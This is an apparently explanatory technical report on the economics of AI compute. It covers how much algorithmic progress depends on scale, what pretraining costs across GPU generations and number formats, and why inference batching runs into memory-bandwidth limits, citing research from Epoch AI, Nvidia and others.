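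Loss is also an unreliable measure of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 scores 137. Radar Digital reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, yet measures of capability have not sped up to match. A method that needs a tenth of the operations to reach a given loss may therefore need more than a tenth to reach a given capability.

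### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assume that an algorithmic improvement reduces the computation needed by the same factor in a small training run as in a large one, but say they lacked the data to test this. If the assumption is wrong, progress in algorithms depends partly on having enough hardware to benefit from it.

Gundlach and colleagues started from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold per year. They trained small models, removed well-known improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped, so all the improvements together saved a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying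 the separate factors.

Much of the missing efficiency seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow. The most important was the move from the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM is an older design that reads a text one token after another and carries forward a running summary. It needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target, which takes larger runs. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the largest runs of 2023, the transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain in efficiency. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together made up 88 percent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

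The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older model is used as the baseline. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with compute, each year's larger models look more efficient relative to an LSTM even if nobody has invented anything since the transformer. The same models might show no progress relative to an early transformer.

However, the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is extrapolated across many orders of magnitude. The two big changes also date from 2017 and 2022, and provide little evidence about the reinforcement learning methods behind more recent gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in published results and found it negligible. Compute and algorithms improved together in the historical record, which makes their effects hard to separate. The controlled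 comparison is therefore better evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence about its size in a frontier model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Beyond that point, a new method would not improve capability until someone built more data centers.

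The real effect is probably smaller. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses invented numbers to show how the result depends on the way companies measure progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model. The new methods appear to save a factor of 3.3. At the 2025 scale, they might save only a factor of 2.5. The difference is modest because compute only tripled between 2025 and 2026. Gundlach and colleagues found such a large effect because they compared methods across more than a decade of growth. Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, because none of them publishes the data that would show it.

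Better chips are more valuable if an algorithm's savings grow with scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture of experts saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If the saving grows smoothly in between, each doubling of compute raises it by about 8 percent. A chip that halves the price of an operation would then give a developer with a fixed budget the equivalent of about 2.16 times as much compute, instead of twice as much. The extra 8 percent is small for a single chip generation, but over a thousandfold increase in compute, the saving would more than double.

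According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even with no limit on the pace of its research. That is about 30 times what DeepSeek-V3 took, so most methods that need scale may work well within the limit. Kaplan's view would conflict with the need for scale only if progress at that size began to stall and better algorithms helped only in ever larger runs.

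## What better chips save in a pretraining run

Pretraining is compute-bound, so a faster chip shortens it almost proportionally. The number of operations in a given run is the same on every chip. An H100 that achieves 40 percent of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s does about 396 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish it in about 29 days.

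Forty percent utilization is realistic for a well-run cluster. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same cost formula but assumes 15 to 35 percent for Chinese developers with H800s, and prices from $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The H800 has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links to other chips. Within those ranges, 10²⁶ operations could cost from $120 million to $560 million on chips with identical peak speeds.

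### Blackwell and Rubin at current prices

The round figure of $2 is now too low. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 per hour on an index of actual deals, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, rented for $9.52 per hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

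At those prices, Nvidia's listed speeds for ordinary matrices and 40 percent utilization throughout, the run costs:

| Chip and format | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Million chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 70 | $192 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 35 | $96 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 31 | $294 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 15 | $147 million |
| B200, 4-bit | 9,000 | 7.7 | $73 million |

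Moving from 16-bit training on H100s to 4-bit training on B200s cuts the chip-hours by a factor of 9.1. The newer chip contributes a factor of 2.3 and the narrower format a factor of 4. B200s cost 3.5 times as much per hour, so the total cost falls by a factor of 2.6. A developer who stays with 16 bits would pay about 50 percent more on B200s than on H100s.

Part of the gain from the format does not need a new chip either. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, supports formats down to 8 bits (Elmeleegy, 2026, *More Performance From Every Byte*). Training in 4 bits on B200s saves 24 percent compared with training in 8 bits on H100s.

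Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is so new that a break-even price is more useful than a market price. Nvidia lists a Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 35,000 trillion for 4-bit training. The 10²⁶ operations would take 17 million chip-hours at 16 bits and 2 million at 4 bits. Training on Rubin would cost less than training on a B200 at $9.52 per hour if Rubin's hourly price were below about $37 for 4-bit training or about $17 for 16-bit training. The 4-bit threshold is higher because Nvidia has put most of the extra speed into lower-precision formats.

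The rental comparison is rough because the two prices come from different measures taken six weeks apart. Rents also depend on how scarce chips are. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026, so rents do not simply follow token prices.

Owners of chips get much better value from the new generation. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with a conventional processor, offers 1.76 times as much peak performance per dollar of purchase price as the H100. It also estimates that a one-gigawatt data center full of GB200 systems would cost $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including the building, electricity and the cost of capital. A rack of 72 GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so each GPU would cost its owner about $1.75 per hour, less than a fifth of the B200's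 rental price. At that rate, the 16-bit run would cost around $50 million.

That figure depends on how long the chips stay useful. If the owner has to replace them after three years, the yearly cost rises by about half. Still, the gap between $1.75 and $9.52 is large enough to suggest that chip owners keep most of the saving while chips are scarce. Large developers tend to own chips or rent them on long contracts, and probably pay something in between.

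### Trends in performance per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more peak performance each year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and the $140 million run would cost about $42 million three years later. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives this rate.

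The estimate adjusts for number formats by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. A developer who also switches to a narrower format can gain more than 49 percent. The adjustment is imperfect for the GB300, the successor to the GB200. The GB300 scores 2.33 times the H100, but according to Nvidia's specifications it is faster than the GB200 only at 4 bits, so a developer who trains in 8-bit or 16-bit formats doesn't benefit from the extra speed.

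Progress has also been uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. Some of the gains behind such comparisons are hard to repeat. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second on GPUs rose only about 20 percent a year, and that further improvements came from narrower number formats and from tensor cores, which are units built for matrix multiplication.

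Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on the same scale and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38, both far above any Nvidia chip. Epoch AI prices them at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. An outside customer would pay more for these chips, but a developer that designs its own can save a lot without any advance in chip technology.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt. The B200 draws up to 1,000 watts and reaches about 2.25 trillion FLOP/s per watt at its listed peak.

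Better energy efficiency saves little money. If H100s draw their full 700 watts for 70 million chip-hours, they use 49 gigawatt-hours. The electricity costs $4.7 million, or about 3 percent of the $140 million, at the 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and 14 percent overhead for cooling and other equipment that Epoch AI assumes in its data center model. Efficiency matters more where a site cannot get additional power.

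Physics leaves room for this trend to continue for a while. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 at peak speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, more than 200 million times as much. The practical minimum is much higher, since each operation erases many bits and signals have to travel along wires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the least energy that conventional chips need to switch transistors, drive wires and cover leakage. It puts their maximum efficiency at about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times that of chips at the time. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, chips would take about 16 years to reach that limit.

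### Training with 8 and 4 bits

The largest gain in moving from H100s to B200s comes from narrower number formats, but it is also the least certain because of rounding errors. A 4-bit number in NVFP4, Nvidia's format, can take only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which lets a block of very small numbers use the whole range and brings storage to about 4.5 bits per number.

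Developers use the narrow format for the large matrix multiplications and keep wider formats for much of the rest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a paper on a 4-billion-parameter model, describes storing the weights in 16 bits, with a separate 32-bit copy for the optimizer, the part of the program that updates them. A single update usually changes a weight by far less than the distance between two adjacent 4-bit values, so rounding the stored weights to 4 bits would erase most updates.

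Rounding gradients needs care because small errors in the same direction add up over many thousands of updates. Nvidia's method rounds gradients up or down at random, so that 2.2 becomes 2 four times in five and 3 one time in five, which is correct on average. The method also mixes the numbers in some matrices before rounding, because otherwise one very large number would determine the scale of its block and push its neighbors toward zero.

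The quality problem is close to solved for 8-bit training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly in 8-bit formats and reported that, in tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of 16-bit training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit version's loss was slightly higher toward the end, but the two versions did about equally well on tasks.

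Larger models seem to lose less from 4-bit training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) found a loss gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training of under 1 percent for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6 percent for one with 8 billion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much bigger test, in which Nvidia trained a model with 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters in 4 bits on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia took copies of the model at three points in the run, continued training them in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and found an average loss gap of less than 0.4 percent. Because the copies had all started from 4-bit training, a model trained in 16 bits throughout might have been somewhat better.

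A gap in loss can be converted roughly into the extra training needed to close it. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls roughly as compute to the power of -0.05. By that rule, closing a gap of 0.4 percent takes about 8 percent more operations, and closing a gap of 1.2 percent takes about 27 percent more. The true figures are probably higher, because the rule ignores the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. But a slightly higher loss does not always make a model worse at tasks. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a smaller model in the same series, Nvidia tried switching to 8 bits late in training. The loss improved but the task scores did not, so the company kept 4 bits to the end.

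*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits became unstable after 300 billion tokens, even with the best available techniques combined. With the last 15 percent of the network in 16 bits, training stayed stable for the full trillion tokens and ended with a gap just under 1.2 percent. A mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters ended with a gap of about 0.8 percent. The ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first, so developers cannot rely on short, cheap tests to choose one.

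Nvidia employees ran or took part in all these NVFP4 comparisons, and Nvidia sells the chips that support the format. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes its run as, to Nvidia's knowledge, the largest demonstration of stable, accurate 4-bit training. That run took 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule, a fifteenth as many as the run in the worked example.

The speed gain can fall well short of the specifications too. Training *Dory1.0-4B* in 4 bits was only about 20 percent faster than in 16 bits, although a B200's listed peak is four times as high in 4 bits as in 16. Attention, weight updates and communication do not speed up, and converting numbers to 4 bits takes time. If multiplications take half the time of a 16-bit run and become four times as fast, the whole run becomes 1.6 times as fast, or 2.5 times if they take 80 percent. Large models spend more of their time on big multiplications,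 so they should gain more than a 4-billion-parameter model. But if the gain were only 20 percent, the B200 run would cost about $245 million instead of $73 million.

DeepSeek-V3's training had a similar shortfall at 8 bits. It achieved roughly 330 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which was 33 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak but only about 17 percent of its 8-bit peak.

Savings from narrower number formats will soon run out. Each halving, from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, has roughly doubled peak speed. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and a 2-bit number can represent at most four values. As formats narrow, the scale factors would also take up a growing share of the memory, and the parts of the run that need wider formats would take up a growing share of the time. Formats of 2 or 3 bits may still work, but a developer can switch to each narrower format only once, whereas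 better manufacturing and chip design can keep improving the speed at a given width.

### Networks, failures and buildings

In a large run, thousands of chips work on the same update and have to combine their gradients before the next one. They also exchange intermediate results when a layer is spread over several chips. Software can overlap some of this communication with arithmetic, but faster arithmetic leaves less time for the overlap.

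Suppose the chips spend 8 seconds of each 10-second update calculating and 2 waiting for the network. Chips that calculate twice as fast on the same network finish the update in 6 seconds, so the run is 1.67 times as fast and utilization drops from 40 to 33 percent. Chip makers therefore have to improve the network along with the chip, and buyers have to pay for both.

Failures waste time because one broken part can stop the whole run. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. It still kept the chips training more than 90 percent of the time by saving the state of the run often and restarting quickly. With 100,000 chips and the same failure rate per chip, an interruption would come about every half hour. Faster chips help because a developer can use fewer of them for the same run.

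Buildings and power equipment do not get cheaper just because the chips improve. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Suppose a new generation doubles the FLOP/s per dollar of server cost and raises the FLOP/s per watt by 40 percent, and that all other costs depend on power. The cost per operation then falls to

0.6 ÷ 2 + 0.4 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.59

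of what it was. The saving is 41 percent, although the servers alone would suggest 50.

### Experiments and staff

The final training run is a small part of what a frontier model costs. Before it starts, developers run experiments at various sizes, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. Final runs accounted for 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclose their spending in stock market filings. If those percentages applied to the $140 million run, its developer would spend between $620 million and $1.5 billion on research compute in all.

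Staff are the other large expense. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67 percent of the development cost to hardware, 29 to 49 percent to research staff and 2 to 6 percent to energy. Hardware's share has probably grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion (70 percent) on compute, though that includes the cost of serving customers. If compute makes up 60 to 70 percent of a developer's spending, halving the price of an operation lowers the total by 30 to 35 percent.

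Experiments also benefit from cheaper operations, but less reliably than the final run. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently, because they sit idle between runs, after failed jobs and while engineers look for bugs. A faster chip does not shorten those delays, and if its hourly price is higher, each idle hour costs more.

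## When decoding is limited by memory bandwidth, and how far batching helps

Cheaper arithmetic lowers the cost of pretraining almost in proportion, but generating text for one user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Batching requests from several users uses more of these units, but the savings depend on which memory reads the users can share.

### Time per step and cost per token

In each decode step, the chips generate one token for each of the B conversations in the batch. The conversations share one reading of the weights, but each has its own KV cache to read. By the roofline model, the step takes at least the larger of two times:

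arithmetic time = 2 × B × active parameters ÷ FLOP/s

memory time = (weight bytes + B × context length × cache bytes per token) ÷ bandwidth

A step produces B tokens, so dividing by B gives the chip time per token:

arithmetic time per token = 2 × active parameters ÷ FLOP/s

memory time per token = (weight bytes ÷ B + context length × cache bytes per token) ÷ bandwidth

A token costs the price per chip-second multiplied by the larger of these times. A larger batch reduces only the time per token spent reading weights. The arithmetic and the cache reads take the same time per token however many users there are.

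Suppose Qwen-2.5 72B, the dense model with 328 KB of cache per token, runs on H100s at $2 per hour, with 2 bytes per weight and 8,000 tokens of context per conversation. Reading the weights costs about $24 per million tokens for a single conversation, but 24 cents with 100 conversations in the batch. The arithmetic would cost only 8 cents. Reading the cache costs 44 cents per million tokens at any batch size, so batching cannot bring the total below that.

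Memory capacity also limits the batch. Eight H100s have 640 GB of HBM, and the weights take up 144 GB. Each conversation's cache needs 2.6 GB, so there is room for about 189 conversations, at a total cost of 56 cents per million tokens. Batching at that size makes generation more than 40 times cheaper, but it still costs seven times as much as the arithmetic alone. With this model and chip, memory bandwidth limits decoding at every batch size once the context exceeds about 1,500 tokens.

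*Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference with Sparse Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025) identifies cache reads as the main bottleneck when reasoning models write long answers, and measurements in *SLIM* (2026) are consistent with this. At a batch size of 256, the attention step used about 90 percent of the available memory bandwidth, and larger batches did not bring it closer to being compute-bound, because each added conversation had its own cache to read. At batch sizes above 64, attention took more time than the layers whose weights the batch shares.

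### The break-even batch size

When contexts are short, the cache hardly matters and the weights decide. The break-even batch size is the one at which the chips take as long to calculate with the weights as to read them. Setting the two times equal gives:

break-even B = (bytes per weight ÷ 2) × (FLOP/s ÷ bandwidth) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

The first two factors depend on the chip and the number format. For an H100 with 16-bit weights, their product is 295. It is also 295 with 8-bit weights, because the H100 does twice as many operations per second and each weight takes half as many bytes. For a GB200 chip with 4-bit weights, it is 312. In the lecture for Patel, Reiner Pope rounds these to 300, so the break-even batch size is about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters.

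The batch size at which reading the weights from memory takes as long as the arithmetic doesn't depend on the size of the model. If a model has twice as many total and active parameters, both steps take twice as long, so they still balance at the same batch size. A sparser mixture of experts needs a larger batch to reach that balance because its ratio of total to active parameters is higher.

Pope estimates that a DeepSeek model reaches the break-even point at 2,000 to 3,000 conversations. This assumes a ratio of total to active experts of 8, since the model uses 32 of its 256 experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3's ratio of total to active parameters is about 18, which puts the break-even point at about 5,300 conversations. For Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, the break-even point is almost 10,000. Pope also recommends using batches two or three times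 the break-even size, since real systems fall short of their listed speeds.

Based on Nvidia's listed 16-bit speeds, the hardware ratio rose from 153 on the A100 to 295 on the H100. Pope describes the ratio as reasonably stable from the A100 onward, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a rise between these two chips. The round figure of 300 is therefore a good approximation for the H100 and Blackwell but not for older chips.

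Large providers have enough users to fill such batches. Pope expects a step to take about 20 milliseconds, roughly the time a chip needs to read all of its HBM once. A longer step would only leave time to read the same data again. A new batch starts every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full, so a request waits at most one step to start. At around 60 steps per second, 2,000 conversations produce about 128,000 tokens per second. Pope recalls that Google reported hundreds of millions of tokens per second for Gemini, about a thousand times as many. Even with DeepSeek-V3's higher ratio, a full batch would be a small fraction of that traffic. A company with a few hundred simultaneous users would have trouble filling one.

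Small batches help a mixture of experts less than the cost formula suggests, because different users need different experts. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the fraction of experts that a batch of B tokens uses as 1 − (1 − f)^B, if each token picks a fraction f of them at random. Kimi's models use 8 of 384 experts per layer for each token. Ten users would therefore need about 73 experts per layer, almost as many as the 80 needed if they shared none. With 100 users, the chips would read about 88 percent of the experts in every step, so further users would add little to the weight reads.

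In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert needs enough tokens to keep the arithmetic units busy. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) measured GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on an H100 and found that use of the matrix units stayed below 16 percent until the number of tokens per expert had grown considerably.

*LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an expert in Qwen3-235B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, needs 1,418 tokens per step on a GB200 to become compute-bound. The formula seems to count a full byte for each 4-bit number. With half a byte per number, the threshold falls to about 430 tokens per expert, or roughly 7,000 in the whole batch. That is still about twice what Pope's rule gives for this model. The rule leaves out the memory traffic for each layer's inputs and outputs, and it uses the ratio for the whole model,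 which is lower than the ratio for the experts alone.

Beyond the break-even point, the network can become the bottleneck. The experts are on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. Elango and colleagues estimate that this transfer takes nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic on a GB200 rack. They count one matrix multiplication per expert, but Qwen's experts have three, so the transfer probably takes closer to three times as long, which would still leave the arithmetic units idle much of the time.

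### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips

Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 includes prompt processing, which Pope's rule leaves out. A GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 chips with a combined memory bandwidth of 576 TB/s. The weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits each, so the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read them. Generating 1,000 tokens for each user takes 1,000 steps, so the weight reads take about 869 milliseconds, however many users share them.

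Each user adds processing time for prefill, cache reads and token generation. Prefill takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt. The cache averages 265 MB during a 1,000-token answer, and reading it once per token takes about 0.5 milliseconds in total. For the arithmetic of generating the answer, Epoch AI gives 0.3 milliseconds in one place and 0.5 in another.

A recalculation supports the lower figure. For each token, the weights require 64 billion operations, which take 0.09 microseconds at the rack's 4-bit peak of 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Kimi has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every head compares the new token with about 8,500 earlier ones, using 512 stored numbers for each. That adds about 68 billion operations, which take 0.19 microseconds at the 8-bit peak, which is half the 4-bit peak. The total is 0.28 microseconds per token, or about 0.3 milliseconds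 for the whole answer.

If the rack overlaps arithmetic and memory reads perfectly, B users get their answers after the larger of

1.3 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of memory reads.

The two are equal at about 1,090 users. If decode arithmetic took 0.5 milliseconds instead of 0.3, they would be equal at about 870, the figure Epoch AI gives.

The rack becomes compute-bound at 1,090 users only because it also has to process their prompts. In decode alone, each user adds 0.5 milliseconds of cache reads and 0.3 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the memory reads always take longer than the arithmetic. This explains why the crossover is so far below the 10,000 conversations that Pope's rule gives for the same model.

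Real systems are much slower than these peak speeds imply. To match measured runs, Epoch AI lowered arithmetic speed to 65 percent of peak and bandwidth to 30 percent, and added a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. Without these corrections, the formulas overestimated performance fivefold on average. The table shows the cost per million output tokens, including prefill, with and without the corrections. It assumes a rack that costs $9.52 per chip per hour, the B200's rental price in late November 2026.

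| Users | Tokens/s per user, peak | Cost, peak | Tokens/s per user, fitted | Cost, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | $1.75 | 124 | $15.40 |
| 300 | 980 | $0.65 | 119 | $5.30 |
| 1,090 | 706 | $0.25 | 103 | $1.70 |
| 3,000 | 256 | $0.25 | 78 | $0.82 |
| 8,700 | 88 | $0.25 | 45 | $0.49 |

At peak speeds, adding users beyond 1,090 saves nothing and slows everyone's answers. With the fitted values, batching helps up to about 8,700 users, because slower memory reads and the fixed delay leave more time to share among them. That crossover is very uncertain because the fitted arithmetic and memory times grow at almost the same rate. Using 0.46 milliseconds for the cache reads instead of the rounded 0.5 would move it to about 6,200.

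### Long prompts, new and reused

Long contexts can push a system toward being limited by either compute or memory bandwidth. Epoch AI finds that with prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack becomes compute-bound at only 130 users. Its model processes the whole prompt from scratch for each request, and the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Pope concludes the opposite, that long contexts make a system bandwidth-bound, because he looks at decode. At the context length where arithmetic and memory access take equally long, the chips are fully busy. Doubling the context from there roughly doubles the memory time and halves utilization, unless the model uses sparse attention.

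Whether memory bandwidth or compute limits a request can depend on whether the system already has a cache for the prompt. A coding agent, for example, may read a file, call a tool and continue with almost the same context each time. If the operator has kept the cache, the rack can skip nearly all of the prefill. With 25,000 tokens of context, generating 1,000 tokens for each user then takes about 0.7 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1.4 milliseconds of cache reads, plus the weight reads. The rack is therefore bandwidth-bound at any number of users, whereas the same requests with new prompts would be compute-bound at 130 users.

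*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reusing cached prompts on an H100. For one type of matrix multiplication, Nvidia's standard activity counter fell from about 97 percent with a new prompt to about 9 percent when nearly the whole prompt came from the cache. At that point, prefill suited the chip as poorly as decode does. This is an extreme case, because at most 16 tokens of each prompt still needed processing. A follow-up message with thousands of new tokens would keep the chip much busier.

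Reusing a cache is still worthwhile because it avoids processing the same context again. In Pope's lecture for Patel, they discuss an AI provider that charges $5 per million tokens to process a prompt and $6.25 to process it and keep the cache for five minutes. Reading a stored cache costs about a tenth of the normal price. As more traffic comes from agents that use the same context repeatedly, operators will need less arithmetic per answer, but every generated token will still require reading the whole cache.

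### The price of speed

A provider can make each user's answer faster by serving fewer users at once or by spreading the model over more chips, but both raise the cost per token. In *Reiner Pope*, Patel says some coding services offer a fast mode with 2.5 times the speed at six times the price. A slow mode would not save nearly as much, because once the batch is large enough to share the weight reads, waiting longer to fill a larger one doesn't reduce the arithmetic or cache reads each token needs.

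Using more GPUs makes reading the weights faster but requires more communication. When several GPUs share a matrix multiplication, each computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before they can continue. Erdil's simplest model assumes four such exchanges per layer, each taking 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds on N GPUs. Llama 3 70B, a dense model with 80 layers, therefore needs 320 exchanges for every token.

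With two H100s and 16-bit weights, reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds and the exchanges between GPUs take about 0.3. Speed peaks at about 234 tokens per second with 26 H100s, when reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and the exchanges take 2.6. With 100 GPUs, the exchanges would take almost 6 milliseconds, and each token would take longer than with 26. Erdil concludes that network delays constrain fast inference more than memory bandwidth does.

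Nvidia researchers Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Efficient LLM Inference* that 128 chips with current memory could give a single user of the same model about 2,100 tokens per second. Erdil's more detailed analysis gives a maximum of 189 on H100s, even with speculative decoding, a technique that generates several tokens per step. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about network delay. Davies and colleagues assume that each exchange between chips takes 1.5 microseconds, while Erdil uses at least 6.8, based on Nvidia's communication software, and adds about 4 to start each calculation. Davies and colleagues also find that delays above roughly 1 microsecond waste much of the benefit of faster memory.

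Running slightly below the maximum speed saves a lot of money. In Davies and colleagues' model, slowing Llama 3 70B by about 7 percent, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user, lets the system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. The system can then serve more users with each read of the weights, and the extra users slow each other down only a little as long as their contexts are short.

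Many services probably run below the break-even batch size because their customers want fast answers. For customers who value speed very highly, Erdil estimates that the best compromise between speed and price for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s is a batch of 247 on 54 GPUs, which gives each user 116 tokens per second at $1.10 per million tokens. That batch is less than a twentieth of the break-even size of 5,300. Decode is bandwidth-bound here partly because the provider chose a small batch, and customers who accepted slower answers would get cheaper tokens from the same chips.

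### Using idle arithmetic and reading less

Several software techniques reduce the memory bottleneck without new chips.

Chunked prefill provides the overlap assumed in the Kimi calculation. The system splits new prompts into pieces and processes them in the same steps as ongoing decodes. The prompts use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, and prefill and decode share one read of the weights. For 1,090 users of Kimi K2.6, prefill followed by decode would take about 2.5 seconds at peak speeds, and perfect overlap would reduce that to 1.4 seconds.

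Perfect overlap is not possible, because only the work on the weights combines well. Each conversation has its own cache, so attention has to run separately for each one. Epoch AI finds that this matters little for prompts of 8,000 tokens but more for longer ones. The technique also needs new prompts to process, so it helps little when most of the context comes from stored caches.

Some operators use separate machines for prefill and decode. Each group can then have its own batch size and its own way of dividing the model among chips, and a long prompt does not interrupt other users' answers. According to Davies and colleagues, DeepSeek's system for DeepSeek-V3 has ten times as many decode machines as prefill machines. The prefill machine has to send each finished cache to a decode machine. For an 8,000-token prompt to Kimi K2.6, the cache is 280 MB and takes about 6 milliseconds to send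 over a typical 50 GB/s link. The bigger drawback is that the decode machines have no prefill work to occupy their idle arithmetic units. If both groups have the same chips, the operator pays for arithmetic capacity it hardly uses.

Compressing the KV cache reduces the reads that sequences in a batch cannot share. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.6 use multi-head latent attention, which stores one list of 512 numbers per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for every attention head. Kimi's 64 heads would otherwise need 16,384 numbers. At 8,500 tokens, the cache shrinks from 8.5 GB to 265 MB, and the time to read it falls by the same factor of 32.

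The system runs attention directly on the short list of 512 numbers. It does this by folding the step that would expand the list into full keys and values into other weight matrices, which avoids repeating the same expansion work for every new token. But each head then works with lists four times as long as usual, so attention takes about four times as many operations.

This can bring attention close to the point where arithmetic and memory balance. In DeepSeek-V3, each of the 128 heads does about 4 operations on every cached number. If a number takes 2 bytes, that is about 256 operations per byte, not far below the H100's threshold of 295. Erdil therefore expects models of this type to become compute-bound at long contexts, unlike most other models. Kimi K2.6 has half as many heads but stores each number in 1 byte, so it also does about 256 operations per byte. However, a GB200 can do 625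 operations at 8-bit precision in the time it takes to read a byte, so Kimi's attention remains bandwidth-bound on that hardware.

Speculative decoding can produce more than one token each time the weights are read. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single forward pass. It can check them in parallel because, as in prefill, the tokens are already available. The main model keeps the tokens before the first rejection and replaces the rejected token with one of its own. The acceptance rule ensures that the output has the same probabilities as if the main model had generated it alone.

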